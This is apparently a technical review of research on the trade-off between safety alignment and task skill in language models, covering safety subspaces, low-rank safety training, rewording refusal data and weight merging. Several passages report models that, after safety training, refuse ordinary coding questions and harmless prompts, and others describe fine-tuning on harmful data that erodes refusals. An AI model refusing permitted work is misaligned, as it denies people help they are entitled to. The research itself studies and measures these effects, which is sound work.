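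For the second strategy, suppose that the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance from the safe model. Moving a distance of up to ε can then widen the safety gap by at most Lε. If g is the gradient of the domain loss at the safe model and L′ is an upper bound on that loss's curvature, the domain gap falls by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′). The proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/L′, so this guarantee holds only if ε is at least that large. A developer who wants a strong safety guarantee needs a small ε and may lose the domain guarantee.

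A limit on plain distance is crude, however, because it treats changes that affect safety like changes that don't. *The Geometry of Forgetting* instead limits ½δᵀFδ, where δ is the update and the matrix F measures how sensitive the safe model's behaviour is to each change. From this limit, the paper derives an "unavoidable" loss of task performance. The loss is unavoidable only for updates that stay close to one particular safe model, and the limit barely restricts changes in directions where F measures little sensitivity.

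Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B. They trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model with LoRA on other datasets.

- **Similar safety data:** They compared two substitutes with identical prompts. The one with answers from GPT-4 preserved performance on Orca better than the one with answers from an older OpenAI model, at every λ above zero. Orca itself worked best.
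- **Context overlap:** With λ between 0.1 and 0.9, a lower domain loss came with a higher loss on Orca. The domain gap was smallest for a dataset of code edits, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's, and larger for Alpaca, another set of general instructions.
- **Distance limit:** Keeping the weights close to the starting model preserved performance on Orca but left a larger domain gap than weighted-sum training did.

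These results fit the theory, but Orca teaches general instruction-following, not refusal. Chen and colleagues also scored both goals by loss on training data and sent the models no harmful requests. The experiments therefore measure competition between two sets of instructions, and it is an assumption that safety and skill compete in a similar way.

### The search for a separate safety subspace

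If safety training used its own directions in weight space, a developer could protect those directions and add skills along the others. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5.

They began with the alignment update, the difference between a model's released, aligned version and its pre-trained base. For each weight matrix, they applied singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of rank-one changes ordered from largest to smallest. The first k left singular vectors, collected in a matrix U, span the candidate safety subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any other update onto it. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned model on a new task and changed the resulting update Δ in one of two ways:

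parallel projection: θ_aligned + PΔ

orthogonal projection: θ_aligned + (I − P)Δ

The parallel version keeps only the part of the update inside the subspace, and the orthogonal version removes that part. The controls are two subspaces of the same size, one built from k randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment update and the other from a random matrix.

The useful task was 20,000 mathematics problems, scored by accuracy on GSM8K. The harmful task was 4,000 unsafe question-and-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (lowest) to 5.

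By squared length, the subspace was not specific to safety, because it did not contain more of the harmful update than of the useful one. For both updates, the share inside grew in proportion to k, as it did for random directions. But the part inside the subspace had a larger effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from Ponkshe and colleagues' scores, gives the share of each fine-tuning effect that remained when they kept half of the directions. The ranges cover the two controls.

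| Model | Mathematics gain, safety subspace | Mathematics gain, controls | Rise in harmfulness, safety subspace | Rise in harmfulness, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39–43% | 56% | 43–45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21–25% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35–43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22–28% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0–14% | 44% | 22–28% |

In every model, the candidate subspace preserved more of both the harmful learning and the gain in mathematics than the controls did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights along its directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful. But in Llama 2 7B, the subspace preserved more than twice as much harmful learning as random directions, and only a fifth more of the gain in mathematics. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models show the same pattern more weakly. The comparison is rough, because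 accuracy is rounded to whole points and the full gain in Llama 2 7B is only ten points, but it is consistent with a subspace that is partly specific to safety.

In a second experiment, closer to a practical defence, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then used orthogonal projection to remove the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. As they removed more directions, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered accuracy less, so targeting the supposed safety directions gave no advantage.

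The researchers also measured how far the leading directions of each pair of updates overlap. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the harmful and alignment updates, which might be expected to overlap most because harmful training undoes alignment. When the researchers replaced the alignment update with one from training only on safe replies, it overlapped most with the mathematics update. In some models, activations on harmful prompts from one dataset also overlapped more with activations on mathematics prompts than with those on harmful prompts from another dataset.

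Several checks support these findings. The pattern held in a Llama model that the researchers had made safer with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. It also held in the smallest Qwen model when they projected one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, projection barely changed general knowledge or over-refusal, so neither explains the changes in harmfulness.

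### From shared directions to a conflict

The alignment update used by Ponkshe and colleagues is a poor sample of pure safety training because it also improved mathematics. GSM8K accuracy rose from 5% to 20% between the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B, and from 21% to 47% in the smallest Qwen model. An update that improves mathematics this much will naturally contain directions that matter for mathematics. The safety-only updates avoid this problem but had little effect on safety. In Llama 2 7B, safety-only training lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released aligned model scored 1.74.

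Moreover, two updates that share directions need not conflict. They may reinforce each other, and the overlap measure gives the same value whether they point the same way or opposite ways. Even when they do oppose each other, a model that satisfies both goals may exist, as an example from the previous section illustrates:

S = 5(x − 1)² and D = 5(x + y + 1)²

The safe model starts at (1, 0), where the domain loss is 20. Domain training by gradient descent lowers x and y equally and ends at (0, −1), where the domain loss is zero but the safety loss is 5. Removing the change in x from this update gives (1, −1), where the safety loss is zero again but the domain loss is 5. Removing only part of the change in x gives a result in between, so safety and skill appear to trade off, just as in the contaminated-data test. But further domain training that changes only y reaches (1, −2), where both losses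 are zero. Projecting a finished update can therefore lose skill that training within the remaining directions would recover.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested only finished updates, so their result applies most directly to defences such as SafeLoRA, which projects a fine-tuning update onto the alignment update where the two differ too much. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) independently checks that method. SafeLoRA improved safety and reduced accuracy in both Llama models on all four fine-tuning datasets. Results for Qwen models differed, and SafeLoRA made an 8B Qwen model trained on science questions both less safe and less accurate.

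Projection during training has had better results. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu et al. (2026) remove the part of each safety gradient that would disturb the model's general abilities. They report strong safety without a loss of accuracy on general tasks, although Young notes losses of up to 2.67% in mathematics and coding. GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, builds the subspace differently, taking the statistics of the inputs into account when it splits the weights into safety-relevant and irrelevant parts. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only linear subspaces, and an earlier version of their paper was titled *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, without the word "linearly".

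The choice of tasks is also narrow, with one useful skill and one source of harmful training data. Some forms of skill training may not harm safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety.

### The claim that the gradients generally oppose each other

Some researchers go further and argue that training for a skill pushes a model away from safety. There is evidence of local conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the task and safety gradients were more than 90° apart in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), training Llama-2 on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca also lowered its loss on harmful data, so harmful replies became more likely.

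*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety can erode even if fine-tuning starts at right angles to the directions that matter for it. The curvature of the task loss bends the path towards those directions as a constant sideways force would, so the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This argument applies to fine-tuning that takes no account of safety, and a model that is both safe and skilled may still exist off that path.

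The most sweeping claim comes from Yao (2025), who states as a theorem in *The Alignment Trap* that the gradients for capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned" in highly capable models. Yao supports this with a two-sentence proof sketch, which argues that a model becomes more capable by learning broad statistical patterns, whereas safety consists of sharp, arbitrary exceptions to them. On this argument, learning the patterns smooths over the exceptions, so a step that improves capability is likely to reduce safety. Yao proves several other theorems in the appendix but not this one, and measures no gradients. Yao also does not define "generally" or say how capable a model must be for the theorem to apply.

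Both assumptions in the sketch are doubtful. Many skills depend on sharp exceptions. A doctor has to know which two drugs are dangerous together, and one wrong character can break a program. Refusal, by contrast, looks like a fairly broad pattern. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one dominant direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B governs refusal, while several smaller directions represent more specific features. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example closely matches the gradient from a whole batch of safety examples, which would be surprising if each safety rule were an arbitrary exception.

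Even a complete proof of Yao's theorem would not show that making a model safe substantially reduces its competence, because the gradients of the two losses can be exactly opposed at a best compromise where both losses are close to zero.

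## The case that the conflict comes from how updates are made and combined

A real conflict between safety and competence would limit every training procedure. If a developer can recover most of the lost skill by computing the update differently, while keeping the same goals and even the same harmful requests in the training data, then most of the loss was avoidable. Several research groups have done this, some by changing the safety training and others by rescaling or adding finished updates.

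### Safety training with a rank-one update

The clearest case involves reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, so developers follow it with safety training, which can damage the reasoning. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) attribute this damage, called the safety tax, to full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in any direction. They studied three Qwen and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they had learned to reason by imitating that much larger model. Their safety dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with a one-sentence thought ("I should not answer this question!") and a refusal.

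The models were trained on this data by full fine-tuning for five epochs and, separately, with LoRA for ten. Llama Guard, a classifier model, labelled their answers to 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark as safe or unsafe. The skill tests covered competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and coding. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but much less accurate. With LoRA at rank 1, the best versions of the 7-billion-weight model were more accurate than the original on every test, and their safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only about 0.03 lower than after full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the 14-billion-weight model became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and lost a little accuracy.

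Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation rests on the stable rank of an update:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖_2²

Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. An update with one dominant direction has a stable rank near 1, and an update with 50 equally strong directions has a stable rank of 50. In most layers of the 14-billion-weight model, the full safety update had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Since a rank-1 update taught the model to refuse about as well, most of those directions weren't needed to pass the safety test.

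Experiments that varied the LoRA rank support part of this explanation. Reasoning accuracy generally fell as the rank rose, slightly up to rank 8 and more after that. But safety also fell as the rank rose from 4 to 64, and full fine-tuning was safer than rank 64. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise.

The location of the update also matters. Each layer of these models has an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), and the MLP contains three weight matrices: the gate, up and down projections. Training only the MLPs worked as well as training both blocks. Training only the up projections often worked just as well, and better on the coding tests, while training only the down projections gave a noticeably worse trade-off. Training only the middle 16 of the 48 layers was almost sufficient, and training 16 earlier or later layers gave worse results.

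### Why surplus rank could damage a skill

Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove a version of their explanation for linear models. Each task has an ideal linear map Θ from inputs to outputs. Its inputs carry a signal in some directions and weak noise in the others, so the loss of a model with weights W is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²

Here P projects onto the signal directions, s is the signal strength, and σ is the noise strength. The skill and safety signals are orthogonal. The model starts at the ideal map for the skill, Θ_skill, and then trains on safety alone.

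On the safety data, the weights that carry the skill respond only to noise. Deleting them lowers the safety loss very slightly, so full fine-tuning that runs to convergence deletes them all and ends at Θ_safety. The loss on the skill is then at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero. A rank-r update has less freedom. It spends as much rank as it needs on the safety map and uses any surplus, Δ, to delete the strongest directions of the skill map. Apart from a vanishing term,

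skill loss ≤ C · Δ / d_skill

where d_skill is the stable rank of the skill map. With one surplus rank, the limit is 83% of C if d_skill is 1.2, 6.5% if it is 15.5 and 0.8% if it is 118.5. In simulations with these three values, no LoRA rank did well on both tasks in the first case, a narrow range of ranks did in the second, and a wide range did in the third. The rank must also be high enough for the new task: if it is far below the stable rank of the safety map, the safety loss stays close to C.

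The theorem shows how training can destroy a skill without a real conflict between skill and safety, but it assumes from the start that there is almost no conflict. The weights Θ_skill + Θ_safety bring both losses close to zero, and full training on safety alone moves past them. A low-rank update is only one way to stay near those weights. If the signal in the safety data is much stronger than the noise, gradient descent learns the safety map quickly and erases the skill slowly, so stopping full fine-tuning early would also work in this model.

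### Limits of the low-rank result

The theorem implies that LoRA should protect a low-dimensional skill poorly. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and scored its skill on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. They suggest that following instructions has a lower dimension than reasoning, but they did not measure the dimension of either skill. The model is also much smaller than the reasoning models, so this one result can't show whether the skill's dimension or the model's size caused the failure.

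Rank may also not explain the successful cases. The researchers used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, so a rank-1 update may have changed the weights much less overall. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA safety training left medical and financial models very close to their starting weights. Their medical model showed an ordinary trade-off between safety and skill. With LoRA, 81% of its replies to harmful prompts were safe and its average medical score was 59.8, compared with 90% and 58.6 with full fine-tuning.

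Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the safety of the reasoning models with direct requests, without the disguises and rewordings that attackers use, and ran no over-refusal benchmark. Their skill tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they capture some over-refusal, and an appendix notes that the fully fine-tuned models would often refuse coding questions. The standard test software hides these refusals by starting each reply with a sentence that introduces a program, so they removed that sentence. Part of the coding accuracy lost in full fine-tuning was therefore due to over-refusal, not lost ability.

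However, skill tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, one of the three that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, originally refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It refused 41.2% after safety training with a method called SafePath and 36.4% after training on a dataset called STAR-1. DirectRefusal teaches only refusals and has no harmless requests to answer, so a LoRA model trained on it could also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

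### Rewording the safety data

Full-rank training can also preserve most of a model's reasoning if the training data is changed. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the loss of reasoning comes from training a model on replies unlike its own. They asked the reasoning model s1.1-7B to restate the thoughts and refusals in DirectRefusal in its own words, and kept the original if a rewording was too long or commented on the instructions. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on either the original or the reworded data.

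| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Trained on the original replies | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Trained on the reworded replies | 48.7% | 96.3% |

Rewording removed about three quarters of the loss in accuracy but lowered safety by three points. Both runs used the same harmful requests and the same refusal policy, so a conflict between the goals can't explain those 30 points. The benefit depends on the data, though. Rewording removed about three fifths of the loss with another safety dataset, R1-ACT, but only a fifth with STAR-1. *ThinkSafe* (2026) extends the idea by having the model generate its own safety data, and reports favourable trade-offs for Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

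The model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where random guessing scores at least 10%. Many of its replies must have contained no valid answer, so some of the lost accuracy was probably not lost knowledge.

### Adding a safety update to a domain expert

The studies described so far changed how a developer makes a safety update. Thakkar and colleagues took finished models and changed only the way of combining them. Their method, MergeAlign, is task arithmetic with both merge coefficients set to 1.

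The base model is Llama-3-8B. The safety update comes from its Instruct version, and the domain updates come from public models specialised in medicine and finance. The table shows the average score on five tests per domain and the share of safe replies to 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

| Model | Medicine | Safe replies | Finance | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
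| Safety parent | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| Domain parent | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Domain parent after LoRA safety training | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| SLERP of the two parents | 62.2 | 92.3% | 73.2 | 92.4% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

MergeAlign nearly matched each parent in its speciality. It kept 99% of the medical expert's advantage over the safety parent, and 89% of the financial expert's. SLERP was less safe, probably because it splits a fixed total weight between the parents, while MergeAlign applies both updates at full strength. Lowering either update's coefficient below 1 made MergeAlign's results worse, which fits this explanation.

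In finance, the merged model scored 6.8 points lower than the expert on ConvFinQA, which tests numerical questions about financial reports, and 5.4 points lower on recognising names. Most of this loss is hidden in the average by a gain of 8.8 points in classifying the sentiment of financial news, a task at which the safety parent was already better than the expert. The "safety" update also includes general instruction training, which by itself raised the medical average from 51.6 to 58.1. An update that trained only refusal would not provide this gain to offset any interference.

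The comparison with safety training is biased towards merging, because Thakkar and colleagues trained the experts on only 7,000 preference examples, whereas merging drew on all the alignment work behind a commercial release. They also did not measure over-refusal or test requests that are dangerous specifically in medicine or finance. Safety and domain competence are most likely to require different answers on those prompts.

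MergeAlign also worked with a Qwen2.5 coding model, but with Qwen2.5-Math it reduced both safety and mathematical skill. Dropping half of the update entries with DARE did not solve the problem. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends on reasoning abilities that are sensitive to weight changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's models kept their mathematical skill after safety training, but that training used a rank-1 refusal update, a far smaller change than the full difference between a base model and its Instruct version.

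### Shrinking the domain update

A developer who fine-tunes a model that is already safe needs no separate safety update. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_finetuned = θ_aligned + λτ_domain

The merge just multiplies the domain update by λ, which is less than 1. The experiments tested the aligned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning, medical advice, code and software tool use. For each task, the models were trained with LoRA from three random seeds, and λ was chosen on validation data. WildGuard, another safety classifier, evaluated replies to harmful requests from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The pattern is clearest for Llama.

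| Task | Task score: aligned, fine-tuned, merged | ASR on HEx-PHI: aligned, fine-tuned, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3, 67.8, 69.2 | 1.2%, 12.4%, 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.524, 0.571, 0.574 | 1.2%, 38.9%, 4.1% |
| Code | 71.6, 74.2, 75.3 | 1.2%, 11.7%, 4.3% |
| Tool use | 0.898, 0.899, 0.927 | 1.2%, 3.5%, 2.4% |

On every task, the merged model was safer and better at the task than the fine-tuned model. Across all three models, the merged model had a better task score and a lower ASR on both sets of requests in 8 of 12 cases. In those cases, fine-tuning had moved the weights further than was good for either goal. The exceptions were mostly small, but Qwen's ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 8.1% to 9.4% on tool use.

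The medical advice scores measure only how similar a reply is to a real doctor's, which is weak evidence of medical competence. The choice of λ is also fragile, because the validation data measured task performance and not safety. When SLERP replaced plain averaging, the Llama medical model scored slightly higher, at 0.579, but its ASR on HEx-PHI was 24%. The search for λ may have settled on a larger share of the fine-tuned model. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or measure over-refusal.

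If fine-tuning suppresses refusal without erasing it, shrinking an update would restore safety easily. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* supports the idea that refusal is only suppressed. The original safety mechanisms were still present in four reasoning models, and LoRA training on a few layers reactivated them without reducing reasoning performance. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that needs no training. It takes the activation direction that governs refusal in the aligned base model and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This made the fine-tuned model much safer and preserved its domain skills.

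### Mixing the weights before and after alignment

Alignment can also damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a set of answers but only 40% of them are correct, the gap is 0.5. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages these gaps, so lower is better. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) mixed pre-trained models with their aligned versions, mainly by SLERP. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B, where λ is the aligned model's share of the mix. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and ToxiGen measures how well it avoids toxic text.

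| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Hard mathematics | IFEval | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 38.8% | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 46.8% | 48.2% | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 52.9% | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 55.1% | 76.2% | 58.2 |
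| 1 (aligned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 55.8% | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the mixture was 1.9 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the better of its two parents, and it had less than half the calibration error of the aligned parent. The test has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy is roughly half a point and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The best mixture of the 27-billion-weight Gemma gained 2.5 points over its better parent, and Hu and colleagues found that the benefit generally grew with model size.

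The mixture that scores best on MMLU-Pro solves far fewer hard mathematics problems than the aligned model and follows instructions about half as often. It is also no safer on ToxiGen than the pre-trained model. Even at λ = 0.9, the mixture keeps almost all of the aligned model's mathematics and instruction-following performance but loses about two thirds of the safety gain from alignment. In Hu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, every mixture scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the pre-trained model, by up to 2.5 points, although they write that no mixture is less safe than that model.

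Hu and colleagues' results differ from Farn and colleagues' because Hu and colleagues scaled down the alignment update, whereas Farn and colleagues kept the aligned model intact and scaled down the domain update. MergeAlign also did best with the alignment update at full strength. Increasing its strength further did not help, at least in Gemma-3-12B, where doubling it reduced accuracy on hard mathematics from 56% to below 1%.

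### What a merge better than both parents proves

If a merged model beats both parents on every score, it Pareto-dominates them, so neither parent was on the Pareto front. At least part of each parent's loss in safety or competence was therefore avoidable. But safety and competence can still trade off along the front.

The earlier two-weight example shows how this can happen if we give the model a third weight, z, and add the term 5z² to both losses. Both losses are then lowest when z is zero. Suppose random differences in training leave the parents with opposite errors in z.

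| Model | Weights | Safety loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 10.5 |
| Domain parent | (0, 1, −1) | 10.5 | 5 |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Best equal-weight compromise | (0.909, 0.909, 0) | 0.4545 | 0.4545 |

The average beats both parents on both goals because their errors in z cancel. The conflict between the goals is the same as it was without z. The front still runs from a safety loss of 0 and a domain loss of 5.5 to a safety loss of 5.5 and a domain loss of 0, and the average isn't on it. The front would be a single point only if one model reached the lowest possible loss on both goals at once, and beating two flawed parents isn't evidence that any model can.

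Clear cases of this kind are rare in the experiments. In Farn and colleagues' results, plain averaging did at least as well as both parents on all three scores in 2 of 12 cases, Gemma on reasoning and Qwen on code. The safety differences in both cases are tiny. On AdvBench, the aligned Qwen model gave harmful answers to 2 of 520 requests, and the merged coding models did so for 5 of 1,560 requests across all three seeds.

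More often, a merge beats both parents on only one score, which is weaker evidence that the conflict comes from how updates are combined. For Gemma-3-12B, the mixture at λ = 0.4 dominates the aligned parent on MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration. No mixture dominates the pre-trained parent, which is less accurate but much better calibrated. As λ rises from 0 (the pre-trained model) to 0.4, accuracy improves but calibration worsens. Beyond 0.4, both worsen, and this further loss is avoidable if only these two scores matter. If ToxiGen is also considered, no mixture dominates the aligned model.

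MergeAlign's merged model nearly matches each parent at what that parent does best, so any conflict between safety and domain competence on the tested prompts must be small at these expert models' level of skill. Merging a stronger medical model might still require giving up some safety or some competence.

A better procedure can also improve on some methods but leave a trade-off with others. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, trained separate models to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. They subtracted the weights of each bad model from those of its good counterpart and added the two differences to the base model. On three base models, a preference model scored the combined model as both more helpful and more harmless than two methods that train for both goals at once. But Reward Soup, which averages separately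 trained helpful and harmless models, was more harmless on all three, and less helpful.

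## Whether the two updates point against each other, and where

Researchers can measure the angle between two updates before merging them. The updates should point in opposing directions if safety and a skill need opposite changes to the same weights, but their directions could be unrelated if the loss comes only from how developers combine them. In the published cases, the updates hardly oppose each other, yet merging can still do serious damage.

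### What a cosine between two updates can show

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle:

cos(τ_1, τ_2) = (τ_1 · τ_2) / (‖τ_1‖ ‖τ_2‖)

The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, with either sign. For a model with a billion weights, that is about 0.00003. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, measured a cosine of 0.011 between an update for refusing harmful requests and an update for grading how harmful a request is. This is about 350 times the chance level, so the two updates do overlap slightly, although the angle between them is still 89.4°. Because the cosine is positive, the small shared part reinforces both updates.

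Chance is a poor baseline, because two training runs that share a base model and a chat format could easily have more in common than random directions do. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) adds an upper reference point. McClendon used LoRA to train one Qwen3-8B specialist on the easier tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps, and another on the harder tasks. The two specialists' updates had cosines between 0.06 and 0.10, compared with below 0.0001 for random LoRA updates of the same shape and about 0.8 for updates from two checkpoints of a single run. McClendon advises against quoting such values as a number of standard deviations from chance, since the chance variation is so small that almost any cosine looks enormous.

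Cosines near zero are also typical of task vectors, according to *DivMerge* (2025), and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the updates of randomly selected public checkpoints were largely orthogonal. A cosine of 0.011 is therefore not evidence of anything special about refusal and harm grading.

A single cosine for a whole model can hide local conflict. If two updates had a cosine of 0.5 in half of the network and −0.5 in the other half, with equal lengths throughout, the overall cosine would be zero. In McClendon's pair, the cosine was small in every type of weight matrix, with a maximum of 0.12. McClendon acknowledges that the strongest singular directions of two updates can overlap substantially even when the overall cosine is small, and this check does not exclude that possibility.

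### How orthogonal updates interfere

Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, give an exact formula for the effect of adding two updates u and v. For any loss,

change from both = change from u alone + change from v alone + I(u, v)

For a smooth loss, the interaction I is

I(u, v) = ∫∫ uᵀ H(θ_base + su + rv) v dr ds

where s and r run from 0 to 1 and H is the loss's curvature matrix. If the loss curved equally in all directions, I would be proportional to u · v, and orthogonal updates would not interact. With unequal curvature they can.

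The loss L = 5(x + y − 1)² is 5 at the base (0, 0). The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each one alone brings the loss to zero. Adding both leads to (1, 1), where the loss is 5 again because their interaction adds 10, which cancels the two reductions of 5. Averaging them leads to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero.

Orthogonal updates can also do harm without any interaction. In a counterexample from Ji and colleagues, the scores for two tasks are x − 2y and y − 2x, and higher is better. One specialist moves a small distance ε along x and the other moves ε along y. Each gains ε on its own task but loses 2ε on the other, so adding the updates lowers both scores by ε, and averaging them lowers both by ε/2. The cosine between the updates does not show this harm, which a developer can find only by scoring each specialist on the other's task.

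Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, divides the damage into three parts. Let H be the curvature of the first task's loss at its own specialist, and let λ_1 and λ_2 be the merge coefficients. If the loss is quadratic, the merged model's loss on the first task exceeds the specialist's by the sum of

- **shrinkage:** ½(1 − λ_1)² τ_1ᵀHτ_1
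- **alignment:** −(1 − λ_1)λ_2 τ_1ᵀHτ_2
- **overlap:** ½λ_2² τ_2ᵀHτ_2

The shrinkage term comes from applying the first update at less than full strength, and the overlap term comes from the second update's effect on the first task. Only the alignment term depends on whether the updates point in the same or opposite directions, and it is zero when λ_1 = 1. The angle between two updates therefore does not affect the loss relative to the specialist when a developer adds both at full strength. Moayedikia concludes that approximate orthogonality is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good merge.

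In the earlier two-weight example, averaging gave a safety loss of 1.375, of which 1.25 came from shrinkage and 0.125 from overlap. If the domain update had been five times as long, the loss from shrinkage would have stayed the same, but the loss from overlap would have grown 25-fold to 3.125.

The evidence that curvature matters this much in real language models is thin. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, on four classification tasks and evaluated 80 merges for each of three random seeds. A curvature-weighted estimate of the damage had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual rise in loss, compared with 0.39 for the plain squared distance between the merged model and the specialist. The curvature figures came from statistics that the Adam optimizer keeps during training, which may be too crude a substitute for H. *MergeMix* (2026) measured curvature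 more directly in four domains of language-model training and found that moving along one domain's gradient disturbed the other domains less than it disturbed that domain.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the angle between two weight updates helps to choose models for merging. They made specialists by randomly perturbing a model's weights and keeping the versions that improved on a task. They then ranked pairs of specialists, tried at most ten pairs for each combination of tasks, and counted how often the final merge beat the base model on both tasks. Ranking by test scores alone produced such a merge in 49.1% of 525 trials, and adding the overall cosine raised this to 50.5%. Replacing the cosine with the overlap of the leading singular directions in each layer gave 53.1%. They don't claim that these differences are statistically significant, and random perturbations may behave differently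 from trained updates.

### Updates of different sizes

Length affects a merge even when the angle between the updates is fixed. The average of two orthogonal updates of length r has length 0.71r, and their sum has length 1.41r. Averaging many unrelated updates produces such a short update that, in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging*, multiplying it by any factor from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed the merged model.

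Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, tested merging updates of unequal length. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made an update five to seven times as long. When one of the eight updates was this long, average accuracy after merging fell from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. They then shrank the long update to the average length of the others and briefly trained the shrunken model to imitate the original fine-tuned model. Accuracy after merging returned to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES.

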